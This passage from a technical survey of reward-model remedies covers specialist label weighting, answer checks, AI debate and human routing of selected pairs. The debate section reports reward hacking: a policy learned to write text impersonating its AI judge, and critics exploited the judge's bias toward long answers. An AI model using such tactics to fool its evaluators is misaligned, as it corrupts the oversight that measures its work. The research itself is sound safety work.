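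Less noise also means a larger score gap. Suppose half of the hard domain's labels come from specialists, who choose the better response 92% of the time, and half from people who choose it 64% of the time. Unweighted training gives a gap of 1.26. Giving the specialists all the weight raises it to 2.46, the same as in the easy domain. The mismatch disappears here only because the specialists are as reliable in the hard domain as ordinary evaluators are in the easy one.

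One experiment by Driss and colleagues comes closer to testing scores across prompts. They ranked language models by the average score of their responses and chose weights to make this ranking match a ranking from human votes. On language models left out of the training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.88 when the weights were chosen to reduce the ordinary loss. An average over many prompts is sensitive to offsets and scales that the ordinary loss ignores, so training to match the human ranking may discourage the worst mismatches. It can't establish a common unit of quality, because the human ranking is itself a Bradley-Terry fit to votes.

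### Automatic checks

Replacing the preference model with a program that checks answers removes evaluation noise and the tendency to reward fluent mistakes, but only in domains where such a program exists.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured how much this substitution matters. In each run they trained the same 4-billion-parameter language model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts, changing only which prompts and which reward they used. The reward was either a check of the final answer or a score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, the second much harder than the first, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests open-ended conversation.

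| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% |
| Half each, preference model for both | 78.6% | 12.9% | 54.0% |
| Half each, check for mathematics | 81.0% | 14.1% | 46.5% |

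Using a check instead of the preference model to score mathematics prompts gained one or two points in mathematics. Conversation improved far more when a preference model scored chat prompts, and no run that used only checks exceeded a 35.1% win rate. An AI judge decided the conversation results, so they may include errors that it shares with the preference model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower win rates but still put the chat-trained policy well ahead.

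Combining the two rewards brings back the problem of scale. A check gives 0 or 1, while preference-model scores have no fixed unit, so Yin and colleagues divided the scores by 20 to bring the two scales closer. The divisor influences how much each kind of prompt contributes to training, and a different one might have changed the last row of the table. Group normalisation would avoid choosing a divisor, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. Training in two stages also avoids the choice, because the two rewards never appear in the same batch. Training on checked mathematics and then on scored chat gave the best mathematics results of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2% on MATH500 and 14.7% on AIME, with 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

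### Debate as an aid to weak judges

Helping evaluators make better judgments addresses the cause of the mismatch. If this help raised the better response's win rate in the hard domain from 64% to 80%, the score gap there would grow from 0.57 to 1.39. The easy domain's gap would then be 1.8 times as large as the hard domain's, instead of 4.3 times. Debate is one way to provide such help. One AI system answers a question, another criticises the answer, and a weaker judge reads both before deciding.

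Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) at Google DeepMind. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite model judged whether the final answers were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

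Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The policy learned to write passages impersonating the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained one. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

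Averaging eight votes had already removed much of the judge's randomness, so much of the damage in the version without a critic must have come from mistakes the judge made consistently. A learned variance would have been low on the solutions the judge consistently got wrong, but debate addressed those mistakes by giving the judge a reason to look at the solutions again.

Debate worked only under restrictions. When critics could write at any length, they won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title that accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critics to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but risked cutting off explanations of subtle errors. A fixed critic that didn't train alongside the policy gave no improvement over having none. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge was asked which of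 two solutions was better, as in ordinary preference data, than when it was shown only one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the labels without training a policy on them. In five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, it compared debate with a version in which the first model defended its answer without a critic. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judges had worked through the problem themselves.

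| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

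The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In the last two pairings, the changes were indistinguishable from zero. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers, describes a program that failed when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge replied with a table of checks that included a special case for zero, though the program had none, and accepted the answer.

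Where debate helped, further rebuttals after the critic's first message made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it.

Both studies used tasks with known answers, so neither shows that debate works in fiction or legal advice. A judge can check a critic's claim that two contract clauses contradict each other, but it is less clear what to check when the critic calls a story dull. Elasky and colleagues' pilot experiments ran into trouble even in mathematics, because models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. A real flaw in the reasoning therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong.

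### Sending selected comparisons to people

AI judges can label most comparisons cheaply, so people can focus on those where their judgment helps most. This can reduce both noise and the AI judge's systematic errors, as long as people judge those comparisons better than the AI does.

*RLTHF* (2025) started with labels from GPT-4o and added human labels for chosen pairs over several rounds. Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the full dataset. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with labels on 7%. But the method worked on only a quarter of each dataset, so people labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs in use.

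The hard part is choosing which pairs humans should label. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method in Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) predicts how well a preference model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to decide whether a human or an AI labels each pair. The experiments in *Hybrid Preferences* cover preference models and best-of-n sampling, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to policy training.

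*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a simpler rule for collecting data, prioritizing pairs that resemble those the current preference model gets wrong or is unsure about. Looking for wrong predictions can find confident mistakes that routing by variance can miss. But it relies on human-verified labels to reveal those mistakes, so it will miss them if the same fluent answer also fools the people verifying the labels.

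### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Data needed | Main assumption | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature per domain | Some hundreds of held-out labels per domain | The domain is known and its responses don't change much | Scale in units of quality, order of responses, shared errors |
| Separate preference models | A training set for each domain | Each domain has enough good labels | Offsets and scale between domains, noise, shared errors |
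| Weighted training data | A small trusted set from the target domain | The trusted labels are better than the rest | Errors in the trusted set, most differences in scale |
| Automatic checks | Reference answers or tests | The check covers what matters | Domains that no program can check |
| Debate | No extra labels, but more computing | The critic finds real flaws and the judge verifies them | Flaws that both miss, differences of taste |
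| Human labels for selected pairs | Human labels for a minority of pairs | People judge those pairs better than the AI does | Errors that people share, mistakes in pairs nobody selects |
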